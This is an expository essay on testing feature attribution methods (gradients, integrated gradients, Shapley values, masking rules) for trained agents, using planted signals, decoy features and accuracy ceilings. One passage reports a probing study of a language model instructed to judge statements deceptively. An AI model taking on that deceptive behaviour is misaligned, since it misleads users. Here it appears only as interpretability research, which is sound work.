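# Testing attribution methods for trained agents with planted signals and decoy features

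## What attribution methods claim about a trained agent, and why the claims are hard to check

Feature attribution methods explain a trained machine-learning model's output by scoring each feature of its input, such as a pixel, a word or a sensor reading. The score represents how much the feature contributed to the output. People use these scores to debug models, satisfy regulators and look for scientific patterns that a model may have picked up. Researchers built most of the methods for classifiers and later applied them to agents, which take a sequence of actions instead of giving a single answer.

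Attribution scores are useful only if they are correct, and nobody knows the correct scores for a model trained on ordinary data. An experimenter can get around this by training the agent on a synthetic corpus, which is data generated by a rule the experimenter knows. The experimenter includes one feature that the agent needs in order to do well and another that deserves no credit, trains the agent, and then checks how much credit a given method gives each feature.

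### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. At each step, it receives an observation and chooses an action, then the environment moves to a new state and the agent gets a numerical reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which a state is a list of features, such as a car's speed or its position on a map, each with its own range of values. The observation may contain all of these features or only some.

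The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent turns an observation into probabilities of actions. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, often with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Many agents also compute a value estimate, which predicts the return from the current observation if the agent follows its policy. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things to explain: the agent's behaviour (how probable it makes an action), its outcomes (the return it can expect to collect) and predictions of those outcomes. They object that earlier work on agents often conflated them. A feature's score can differ across the three, so a claim that an agent relies on a feature has to specify whether it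 concerns the actions or the return.

### How the scores come about

Let f(x) be the number to explain, for instance the probability that a car brakes, and let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the observation. The oldest tool for deep networks is the gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient for feature i is the rate at which the output changes under a small change to that feature. Computing it takes a single backward pass, but it can be badly misleading where f has flattened out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so the gradient makes x look negligible even though x produced the entire increase.

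Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), repair this by choosing a baseline input x′ and adding up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ(x; x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

In practice, a sum of 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and in the example above the single feature gets its full 0.993. However, the scores depend on the baseline. Take f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), another example from Sarpong and Commey. From the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only x₂ changes along the path. Both results are correct, since each measures the same output against a different baseline.

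Ablation needs no gradients at all. It replaces a feature, runs the model again and records the drop:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

Ablation of an image often means covering part of the picture with a grey patch. Ablation has trouble with redundant features. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two features is on, and both are on. Removing just one leaves the output at 1, so each feature looks useless. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this case in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* against evaluations that remove features one after another.

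Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across a batch of observations, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much the model's performance falls. The drop reflects the feature's role over the whole batch, not its role in any single decision.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Imagine that they start hidden and that someone reveals them one by one in random order. Each feature receives the change in output at the moment of its own unveiling, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. Write v(C) for the model's output when only the features in the set C are visible. Then

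φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of C come before i in a random order. Exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ sets, so anyone with more than about twenty features has to sample orders instead.

Beechey and colleagues imagine a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign gives the direction of its destination (right) and the distance (10 miles). The car turns right with probability 1 when it sees the whole sign, and with probability 0.5 when it sees nothing and has to pick a side at random. If either item alone is enough to send it right, adding the direction first gives the direction a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the distance a score of 1 − 1 = 0. In the other order, the scores are swapped. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25, and the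 two averages add up to 0.5, the total change in probability. Ablation gives both features zero in this case because they are redundant.

Now suppose the car follows only the direction and guesses when the direction is hidden. Adding the distance changes nothing in either order, so the scores become 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance. Yet the two cars behave identically at this junction when the whole sign is visible. Their scores differ only because the cars would behave differently with part of the sign hidden.

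### What stands in for a hidden feature

A trained network needs a number in every input slot, even when an attribution method treats that input as unknown. The choice of that number is called the masking rule. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes this choice as one of two sources of the confusing variety of Shapley methods. The other is how the values are estimated. Most people use one of three masking rules. The last column of the table gives the Shapley values under each rule for a model that outputs its first input, f = X₁. In this example, both inputs are fair bits (0 or 1 with equal probability), X₂ always equals X₁, and both happen to be 1.

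| Masking rule | What replaces the hidden features | v(C) | Scores of X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | The values in a chosen baseline x′ (here 0) | f(x_C, x′_rest) | 1 and 0 |
| Marginal | A draw from their overall distribution, whatever the visible features are | E[f(x_C, X_rest)] | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional | A draw from their distribution given the visible features | E[f(X) given X_C = x_C] | 0.25 and 0.25 |

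A fixed baseline value is the easiest rule to apply but the hardest to justify, because the scores can depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model and an all-zero baseline. Being male scores 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the two versions of the model make the same predictions. Integrated gradients has the same problem because it also uses a baseline.

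The other two rules give different results when features are correlated. Marginal masking gives X₂ no credit, which matches the formula, since X₂ isn't in it. But to do this it has to feed the model pairs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data. Permutation does the same, because shuffling one column breaks its correlation with the others. Conditional masking uses only pairs that do occur, and gives X₂ half the credit because anyone who knew X₂ could predict the output. Researchers have not settled which is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum think the conditional rule confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the marginal rule evaluates a model on inputs it will never receive. The rules seem to measure different things. In a test of attribution, a score above zero for an unused feature can therefore be an error under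 one rule and correct under another.

For an agent, the distribution to draw from is the mix of observations that its policy produces by acting, and Beechey and colleagues define their conditional rule on that mix. Two policies in the same environment can therefore have scores computed from different distributions.

### No answer key on natural data

Attributions are hard to check because they have no labels to compare against, as a classifier's predictions do, and more annotators would not solve the problem. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two possible meanings of "ground truth": the features that produce the label in the world, and the features that move the model's prediction. A faithful attribution has to match the features that move the prediction, even when they are spurious.

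In the standard illustration, as Zhou and colleagues tell it, a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time in a corner of its images, and since most of the cancer cases come from there, the stamp predicts cancer very well. The network may use the stamp, the tissue or both. If a radiologist marks the tumour on every image, the marks record what a doctor would look at, so an attribution map that matches them is plausible. But that map is wrong if the network relies on the stamp. The correct map would then highlight the corner, which most people would take for noise.

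An outline of the object cannot serve as the correct answer either, because the network may be classifying by the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears only in front of trees. High accuracy does not show which features the network uses, since several sets of features may support it equally well. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) points out that models with similar performance can yield divergent explanations.

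Attributions can also be tested without human judgement, by deleting the features with the highest scores and checking whether the model's output collapses. Such tests are useful, but on natural data they bring back the masking problem. An X-ray with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training set, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished between the effects of disturbed data, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead. Retraining the model without the deleted features means the input is no longer unfamiliar, but it creates another ambiguity. As Zhou and colleagues observe, a network that used x₁ may reach the same accuracy from x₂ once retrained, and the test would then reject a correct attribution to x₁.

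Comparing the methods with one another doesn't settle which is right either, because they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review by Dembinsky and colleagues that identified more than 400 evaluation metrics. Most of these metrics lack an outside reference to check explanations against.

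With synthetic data, whoever wrote the generating rule can change a feature and produce another legitimate input, without covering part of the original with grey squares. But the rule alone determines only which features would be useful to a model. Showing which ones a particular network learned to use requires separate evidence.

### A four-bit agent

We can make these ideas exact with a very small agent. It observes four bits, S, T, L and D. S, T and L are independent and fair, and D is a noisy copy of S that matches it 90% of the time. In each episode the agent makes one decision, to hold, go left or go right, so the return is just the reward.

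Going left or right pays +1 if S = 1 and −1 if S = 0, and it makes no difference which way the agent goes. Holding pays 0. If L = 1, the environment adds 4 to the reward whatever the agent does. Suppose that training has produced the following policy:

| S | T | Action | Return if L = 0 | Return if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | Hold | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | Left | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | Right | 1 | 5 |

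With S and T fixed, changing L or D does not change the policy's action. The expected return from any observation is S + 4L, which is what a perfect value estimate would give. Since S and L each equal 1 half the time, the mean return is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. No policy can have a higher mean return, because this one acts whenever acting raises the return and never otherwise. Other policies can also average 2.5, such as going left whenever S = 1 regardless of T, and a log of returns would not show which of these two policies the agent had used.

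S is the planted signal, a feature added to the corpus so that an agent must use it to perform well. D is the decoy, which agrees with S nine times in ten. An attribution method could easily credit D, but the policy does not use it. We know this because the table lists every action the policy takes, but a neural network trained on the same corpus has no such table.

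## What it means for a policy to rely on a feature

Saying that an agent relies on a feature can mean at least five things, and researchers often present evidence for one as if it supported another. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three of them, which concern behaviour, outcomes and predictions. The other two concern the corpus and the inside of the network.

### Five claims about the four-bit agent

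Here π(x) is the action probabilities the policy gives at observation x, V(x) is the agent's value estimate, G is the return, and h(x) is the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes x. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a feature from those activations. The table applies the five claims to the four-bit agent, assuming that this policy produced the corpus and that the agent's value estimate is perfect.

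| Claim about feature Xⱼ | Exact condition | S | T | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts reward | The distribution of G in the corpus differs between values of Xⱼ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It is decodable | A probe on h(x) recovers Xⱼ better than chance | Yes | Yes | Depends on the network | Yes |
| Actions rely on it | π(x) ≠ π(x′) for some x and x′ that differ only in Xⱼ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
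| The return relies on it | The mean return falls when the same policy acts with Xⱼ hidden | Yes | No | No | No |
| The value estimate relies on it | V(x) ≠ V(x′) for some x and x′ that differ only in Xⱼ | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Whenever S = 1, changing T switches the action between left and right. Both actions give the same reward, so correlating features with reward would miss this reliance. L is the best predictor of the return in the corpus (the mean is 4.5 when L = 1 and 0.5 when L = 0), but no action depends on it. D also predicts the return, with means of 2.9 and 2.1, but only because it usually matches S.

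Decodability is the easiest condition to meet. Whether the agent holds or moves reveals S, so an observer can guess D with 90% accuracy even if the network discarded D in its first layer. The action also reveals T half the time, which is enough to guess T with 75% accuracy. L may be absent from a network that computes only actions, but a network that computes actions and the value estimate from shared layers has to keep it.

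Testing whether the return relies on a feature requires a rule for what replaces the feature when it is masked. If a coin flip replaces S, the agent moves in half the episodes whatever the true S is, so its gains and losses cancel and the mean return falls from 2.5 to 2. The fall is smaller if the replacement for S depends on D. Masking changes only what the agent observes, which matters for L. Switching L on in the environment adds 4 to the return, while showing the agent L = 1 when L is really 0 raises its value estimate by 4 without changing the return.

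The return cannot rely on a feature that does not affect the actions, because hiding the feature would not change any action. However, a feature can affect the actions without the return relying on it, as T shows.

How well a feature predicts the return also depends on which agent produced the corpus. If that agent always held, the return would be 4L and neither S nor D would predict it, but S would still be just as useful to a new agent.

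### Four ways for a feature to be irrelevant

A test of an attribution method needs a feature that should receive no credit, so it needs a definition of irrelevance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) collects the definitions in use and calls a feature null when it is irrelevant under the chosen definition. The definitions are stated for a general response Y, which for an agent can be the action or the return. The last two columns of the table apply the paper's main definitions to the four-bit agent.

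| Kind of null | Xⱼ is null if | Not null for the action | Not null for the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The function's output never depends on Xⱼ | S, T (in the policy) | S, L (in the value estimate) |
| Marginal | Xⱼ on its own carries no information about Y | S, T, D | S, L, D |
| Conditional | Xⱼ adds no information once all other features are known | S, T | S, L |
| Risk | The best achievable performance is the same without Xⱼ | S, T (at predicting the action) | S (at earning the return) |

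The risk definition compares the best model that has the feature with the best model that lacks it. An agent that had never seen S could follow D instead and average 2.4, so S is worth only 0.1 by this definition. The trained policy loses 0.5 when a coin flip replaces S. Both numbers are correct, but the 0.1 describes the task, while the 0.5 describes this policy.

Raskutti and colleagues also define a causal null, under which setting the feature to any value leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. They distinguish three degrees of functional irrelevance. A function may ignore a feature everywhere, ignore it only in a neighbourhood of x, or only have zero gradient with respect to it at x.

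The definitions coincide only under special conditions. The functional and conditional nulls agree if the features determine Y exactly, no feature duplicates the information in the others, and some technical requirements hold. The four-bit agent's policy meets the second condition because D differs from S in a tenth of the episodes. If D were an exact copy of S, S would add no information beyond D and would become conditionally null, although the policy would still read S and ignore D.

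A feature's failure to predict reward on its own is particularly weak evidence that a policy doesn't use it. Suppose an agent is rewarded for pressing a button only when exactly one of two independent fair bits is on. Neither bit alone carries any information about whether pressing will be rewarded, but together they determine it. The agent would need both bits, yet screening the corpus for features that individually predict reward would discard both.

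These differences affect which attribution method looks good. Raskutti and colleagues built ten synthetic datasets of 18 features, 12 of which were pure noise. In one, the response depended on the average of two nearly identical features. Integrated gradients and permutation importance gave the near-copies high scores, which is correct if the goal is to find what the function uses. A method that refits the model without each feature gave little credit to any of them, because a near-copy could replace whichever one was removed. The high scores would count as errors if the answer key were the conditional null, and the low scores would if it were the functional null. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods target the same null.

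Even when a method has the right target, a score of zero may not show that the function ignores a feature. Integrated gradients give exactly zero to any feature the function ignores, but they can also give zero to a feature it uses, because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel.

### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over marginal and conditional masking is about what an attribution should describe. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal masking.

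They begin with the object of explanation, which they take to be a technical system whose inputs cause its output. What causes what in the outside world is a separate matter. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that enter the algorithm, so that one can imagine changing the numbers without changing the person. Their next premise is that a feature's contribution is its effect under intervention. Setting one input leaves the others alone, so the hidden inputs keep their usual joint distribution:

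E[Y | do(X_C = x_C)] = E[f(x_C, X_rest)]

Here do(…) is Judea Pearl's notation for setting variables by intervention, and the right-hand side is the marginal rule. The remaining premise, that a feature the function ignores must score zero, rules out conditional masking when features are correlated.

The case for the conditional rule starts from the aim of explaining the data rather than the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) presents the case for both rules and argues that the choice should depend on the application. A scientist often fits a model to learn about a real mechanism, and many models may fit the data equally well. If two features carry the same information and this model happened to use only one, giving the other an attribution of zero would reflect an accident of fitting. Another argument for the conditional rule is the objection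 that marginal masking feeds the model impossible inputs.

The best example for the marginal rule is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features under both rules, and set up to ten features to their means in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further under the marginal ranking. This result adds little support for the marginal rule, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which is how much the log odds fall when that feature moves to its mean. The experiment therefore tested the rankings on the same quantity that the marginal rule computes. But the applicant wants to know that quantity, so the example still supports the marginal rule.

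The best example for the conditional rule is the search for genes that affect a patient's response to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the list than ranking by marginal scores. But when they fitted an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, the marginal scores spread the credit too. A scientist can therefore get some of the benefit of conditional scores by choosing a different model, without changing the masking rule.

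The conditional rule can also credit a feature that the model never received. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on US health-survey data without body mass index, yet body mass index still came out as important under the conditional scores. They suggest this could help detect models that discriminate through proxies for a characteristic their designers left out. But if the question is which inputs the model uses, the result is a false positive.

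*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a further position by including indirect effects, since changing one feature in the world may change others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. The versions also differ in practice, as the conditional one requires estimating expectations that are hard to model, according to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023).

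The premises of Janzing and colleagues seem right for testing whether a trained policy uses D, because that question is about the policy. The objection about impossible inputs remains serious on natural data, but the designer of a synthetic corpus can meet it by making sure that the combinations that separate the features occur. All 16 observations of the four-bit agent occur, including those in which D and S differ. If the question is instead which sensors carry information about reward, D deserves credit.

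### Information inside the network

Probe results are similarly ambiguous, since a network may carry information that does not affect its output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. A probe on one layer separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then split the layer's activations into 16,384 components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They ranked the components by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to them. Only 12 components appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

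Removing 16 components that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped the answer on about 6%, and removing random ones flipped it on 1%. The probe-only components had a much larger effect on the probe's reading.

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the experiment does not show that the probe had found unused information. Removing just 16 components, chosen by alignment together with how active they were, flipped almost as many. But the weights of a successful probe did not identify which components drove the answer, and neither did the gradient ranking, whose top components flipped only about 5%. These results come from one model and mainly one layer.

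Interventions inside a network also need a control, because an arbitrary disturbance can change the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied language models that saw a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. This cue clearly affected the answer, raising the rate at which three models chose it by 64 to 68 percentage points. It was not known whether the later computation that explained the answer also used the cue.

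Eftekharizadeh's standard distinguishes a variable that is present in the network from one that researchers can attribute to particular components, one whose site they can disturb with some effect, and one that the network causally uses. Each positive result needs a control that repeats the procedure with the variable's identity removed, and only the excess counts:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

Δ is the measured effect, I_C is the intervention that is supposed to act through the variable C, and I₀ is the matched control. In one case, a direction that recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95 had a larger effect than a random direction of matched geometry for all three random seeds. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, although the two interventions had changed its activations by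 unequal amounts.

A failed control shows only that reliance is "not established", because the cue could still act through a route that nobody tested. It is therefore not enough to show that a feature is a decoy, which requires positive evidence that the policy does not use it. That evidence can come from how the policy responds to changed inputs, but not from an unsuccessful search inside the network.

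### Predictive features that may not help the policy

A feature can predict reward without improving the performance of the agent that receives it. In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) used a language model to turn each day's news and company filings into numbers such as sentiment and materiality. A trading agent received these numbers along with prices and was trained on data from 2023 and 2024 with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Yang trained separate agents with and without the language model's numbers, and with and without macroeconomic indicators, using five random seeds each. The table gives the mean Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to volatility, for each half of 2025.

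| Inputs | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.010 | 0.809 |
| Prices and news features | −0.411 | 1.001 |
| Prices and macroeconomic features | −0.007 | 1.099 |
| All of these | −0.267 | 1.038 |

The news features were associated with the worst result during the market shock in early 2025, but with a better result than prices alone in the calmer months that followed. With five seeds, Yang found no significant improvement over the price-only agent in the first half, and the all-input agent's improvement in the second half wasn't significant either. The evidence that the features were predictive is also weak. In the training period, the best of them had an average daily rank correlation of only 0.040 with returns over the next five days, and the chosen prompt did poorly in a separate check on February 2025. The study plausibly illustrates the gap between prediction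 and return, but it doesn't establish its size.

It also shows how easily the claims are confused. Yang writes that the agent gives 58% of its decision weight to macroeconomic inputs, but the figure comes from a separate model, a gradient-boosted tree that Yang fitted to predict five-day returns. It describes what predicts returns in the data and doesn't show what drives the agent's trades. The comparison between agents doesn't show this either, because each agent was trained separately. It measures what an agent gains from having the features during training, which is closest to the risk definition of relevance.

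### Policies that behave identically

Training twice on the same corpus produces two networks, which may earn the same return in different ways, so "the policy" is less definite than we have assumed so far. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the modelling version of this observation to Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many good models can reach similar error rates. Researchers call it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film.

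In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for the effect in a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 networks to imitate it on the same data, varying only the random seed. Success rates can't show that networks behave identically, so they used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach and the probability of each transition. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always finished the five jobs.

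Their gradient-based rankings of the ten input features still differed. Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations are "underdetermined", meaning that the same behaviour can have different, equally valid explanations. However, the rankings they print differ only modestly. All 21 listed policies have the same five features in the top five, in varying order. The top feature is always a flag for the end of the episode, which presumably never changes while the agent still has a move to make. If so, a large gradient for that flag describes how the network would respond to an input it does not meet during the task.

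Gross and colleagues took five of the policies that behaved identically on the original task and required seven jobs instead of five. Two failed every time, one succeeded every time, and the other two succeeded with probabilities of 0.176 and 0.94. Identical behaviour on the original task had therefore hidden real differences between the policies, although this result does not show that the differences in ranking caused the failures.

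I think "equally valid" is therefore too generous if the explanation is about the network.

The 82 policies choose the same action in every state they reach, but they can give that action different probabilities, and they can choose differently in states they never reach. Attribution methods are sensitive to both differences. If two networks gave the same output for every possible input, any method with the property that Janzing and colleagues list as implementation invariance would give them equal scores.

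Different claims about a feature depend on different facts. The training corpus determines whether a feature predicts reward, so the answer is the same for every network trained on that corpus. Whether a feature can be decoded depends on the particular network, because two networks can compute the same function but keep different information in their layers. Whether actions rely on a feature depends on the function from observations to action probabilities, including observations the agent never encounters. Whether the return relies on the feature depends on both that function and the environment's rewards.

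Suppose D had matched S in every episode of the four-bit corpus. One network might learn to read S and another to read D. Both would take the same actions and earn 2.5, and no log of their episodes would distinguish them. The observation S = 1, D = 0 would distinguish them, because the network that reads S would move and the one that reads D would hold. The designer of such a corpus could not know in advance which feature was the decoy. In the actual corpus, D is wrong a tenth of the time, so that observation occurs, and a policy has to follow S there to earn the full 2.5. A network that earns slightly less than 2.5 may still be following D in some cases, so each trained network needs its own check.

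## Planted signals and how they prove that a feature is used

To test an attribution method, an experimenter must already know something about a trained agent, such as that its actions depend on a particular feature. To establish this with a planted signal, the experimenter builds the corpus so that no agent can do well without using the feature. An agent that does well must therefore use it. This conclusion doesn't require looking inside the network or trusting an attribution method.

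### How to plant a signal

1. Choose a feature whose place in the observation is known. For the four-bit agent this is S, which has an input slot to itself. In an image it could be a watermark that always falls within the same rectangle, and in a text it could be a single word.
2. Tie the reward (or the label, for a classifier) to the feature. In the four-bit corpus, moving pays +1 if S = 1 and −1 if S = 0.
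3. Remove other routes to the same information, or work out how much they give away. The simplest way is to draw the feature at random, independently of everything else the agent observes. The four-bit corpus leaves one route open on purpose, since D matches S 90% of the time.
4. Train the agent in the usual way.
5. Verify that the agent uses the feature, by comparing its performance on fresh episodes with the best that any agent could achieve without the feature. A second check is to change the feature while holding the rest of the observation fixed, and see whether the action changes.

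Experimenters have often neglected the other features a network could use. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues built a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. They found that a network could classify accurately from the background alone, and concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. The dataset therefore couldn't show that an attribution to the animal was wrong. In 2019, Yang and Kim had instead assumed that an attribution should credit an object that predicts the background label, although a network could get every label right from the background.

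Cutting the animal out doesn't solve the problem either, because a dog-shaped hole in the background still reveals that the animal was a dog.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Zhou and colleagues close the other routes by scrambling the labels. Take a set of X-rays labelled "cancer" or "healthy". For each image, keep the original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer". The tissue in the image is now related to the new label only through the old one. A classifier that ignores the watermark can do no better than recover the old label perfectly and then bet on the more likely outcome of the scrambling, so its expected accuracy is at most

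p* = max(r, 1 − r)

If r = 0.8, the ceiling is 80%. If r = 0.5, the tissue carries no information about the new label and the ceiling is 50%. The watermark predicts the new label perfectly. A classifier whose expected accuracy exceeds the ceiling p* must therefore be using the watermark. With more than two classes, the ceiling is the largest probability with which the scrambling maps any one class to any single class, including itself.

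This holds for expected accuracy, and a classifier can beat the ceiling by luck on a finite test set. For N test images, the probability that a classifier without the watermark reaches accuracy p or more is at most

Σ Binom(n; N, p*), summed from n = ⌊pN⌋ to N

With 200 images and p* = 0.5, a classifier that guesses has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% accuracy and about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of reaching 95%. The test images must also be new, because a large network can memorise scrambled labels for the images it trained on.

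A classifier can use the absence of a watermark as well as its presence. Suppose positive images carry a watermark at the top edge and negative images carry one at the bottom. The network may classify an image as negative because the top edge has no watermark, and attribution to that edge would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere in the "joint effective region", which contains every pixel that any of the manipulations could have changed.

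### The same argument for returns

Zhou and colleagues state their guarantee for classifiers. Extending it to agents is an inference, though a short one. Let J(π) be the mean return of policy π, and let J*₋ⱼ be the highest mean return of any policy whose actions cannot depend on feature Xⱼ. Then

if J(π) > J*₋ⱼ, the actions of π rely on Xⱼ.

If they did not, π would itself be one of the policies that J*₋ⱼ covers, and its return could not exceed the maximum.

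For the four-bit agent, we can calculate the ceiling by hand. L adds 2 to the mean return whatever the agent does, so only the reward from moving matters. An agent that sees S moves only in the half of episodes where moving gains 1, for an average of 0.5. An agent that sees D but not S does best to move whenever D = 1. It gains 1 in 45% of episodes and loses 1 in 5%, for an average of 0.4. An agent that sees neither averages 0 whether it moves or holds.

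| What the agent can use | Best strategy | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| S | Move if S = 1 | 2.5 |
| D but not S | Move if D = 1 | 2.4 |
| Neither S nor D | Hold | 2.0 |

Only a return above 2.4 proves that the agent uses S. A return of 2.3 would prove that it uses S or D without showing which. More generally, if D matches S with probability c (at least one half), following D earns 2 + (c − 0.5), and the margin between the best policy and the ceiling is

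2.5 − (1.5 + c) = 1 − c

The margin is 0.5 when D is pure noise and 0.1 at the actual copy rate of 0.9. When D is a perfect copy, the margin is zero, and even the highest return can't prove that the agent uses S.

A narrow margin also takes more episodes to detect. The four-bit agent's return has a standard deviation of about 2.06, and most of that variation comes from L. It therefore takes roughly 3,800 episodes for an average of 2.5 to lie three standard errors above 2.4. But the experimenter knows L in every episode and can subtract the bonus from L, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 and the number of episodes to 225.

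In longer episodes, an agent may be able to infer S from earlier observations and rewards, which a classifier can't do. Suppose that S stays fixed for ten steps and that the agent sees its reward after each one. Leaving out the bonus from L, an agent that observes S averages 5. An agent that observes neither S nor D can still average 4.5 by moving once, seeing whether it gained or lost, and then moving or holding for the remaining nine steps. An experimenter who took "always hold" as the best strategy without S would set the ceiling at 0 and accept agents that had never used S. The ceiling has to be the highest average reward that any policy can get without observing S, including policies that remember earlier observations and rewards. Drawing S afresh at every step would prevent the agent from inferring it in this way.

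The ceiling has to be calculated from the generating rule, which is a good reason to keep the rule simple. Training a second agent without the feature gives only a lower bound on the ceiling, because a better policy may exist that training didn't find.

### What Zhou and colleagues found

Zhou and colleagues used their guarantee to test three kinds of attribution: saliency maps on images, and attention weights and rationales on text.

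The saliency map tests used photographs of eight bird species, 1,200 of each. Each network, a standard image model (ResNet-34), was trained to tell two similar species apart. The planted signal was one of five: a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels or a watermark. With r = 0.5, only the signal predicted the label. Of the 100 trained networks, the tests used the 70 with an accuracy above 95%.

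They measured the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell inside the region of the signal, and expected it to be close to 100%. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), GradCAM (which uses the last layer of image filters), LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses as patches of the image are hidden) and SHAP (which approximates Shapley values). None was consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A map that scored every pixel equally would have averaged 40%. The methods often located a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction.

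Some of this shortfall may not be error. A network can hardly detect that the centre of a photograph is dimmed without comparing it with the edges. The edges carry no information about the label on their own, but they help the network detect the signal, so a correct method could attribute some of the prediction to them. Expecting 100% is safer for the watermark, which a network can detect without using the rest of the image.

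Two follow-up tests checked whether the maps reflected changes in the network's reliance on the signal and in the signal's visibility. As a network trains and its accuracy rises above 50%, it must be relying on the signal more, so the share of attribution in the signal's region should rise too. This happened consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. That was also the only combination in which attribution increased steadily as the signal became more visible, for example as the font grew from 7 to 15 pixels. Weaker attribution for less visible signals makes the maps less useful for finding hidden artefacts, which people need more help finding than obvious ones.

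Zhou and colleagues varied r from 0.5 to 1 in another 120 networks, which made the birds more informative as r rose. They treated the signal region and the rest of the image as two players and calculated their Shapley values for accuracy. For a nearly perfect classifier, the signal's share should be at least 1.5 − r. As expected, SHAP's scores for the watermark fell as r rose, and plain gradients followed the predicted range on images that contained the watermark. The other signals showed no such pattern.

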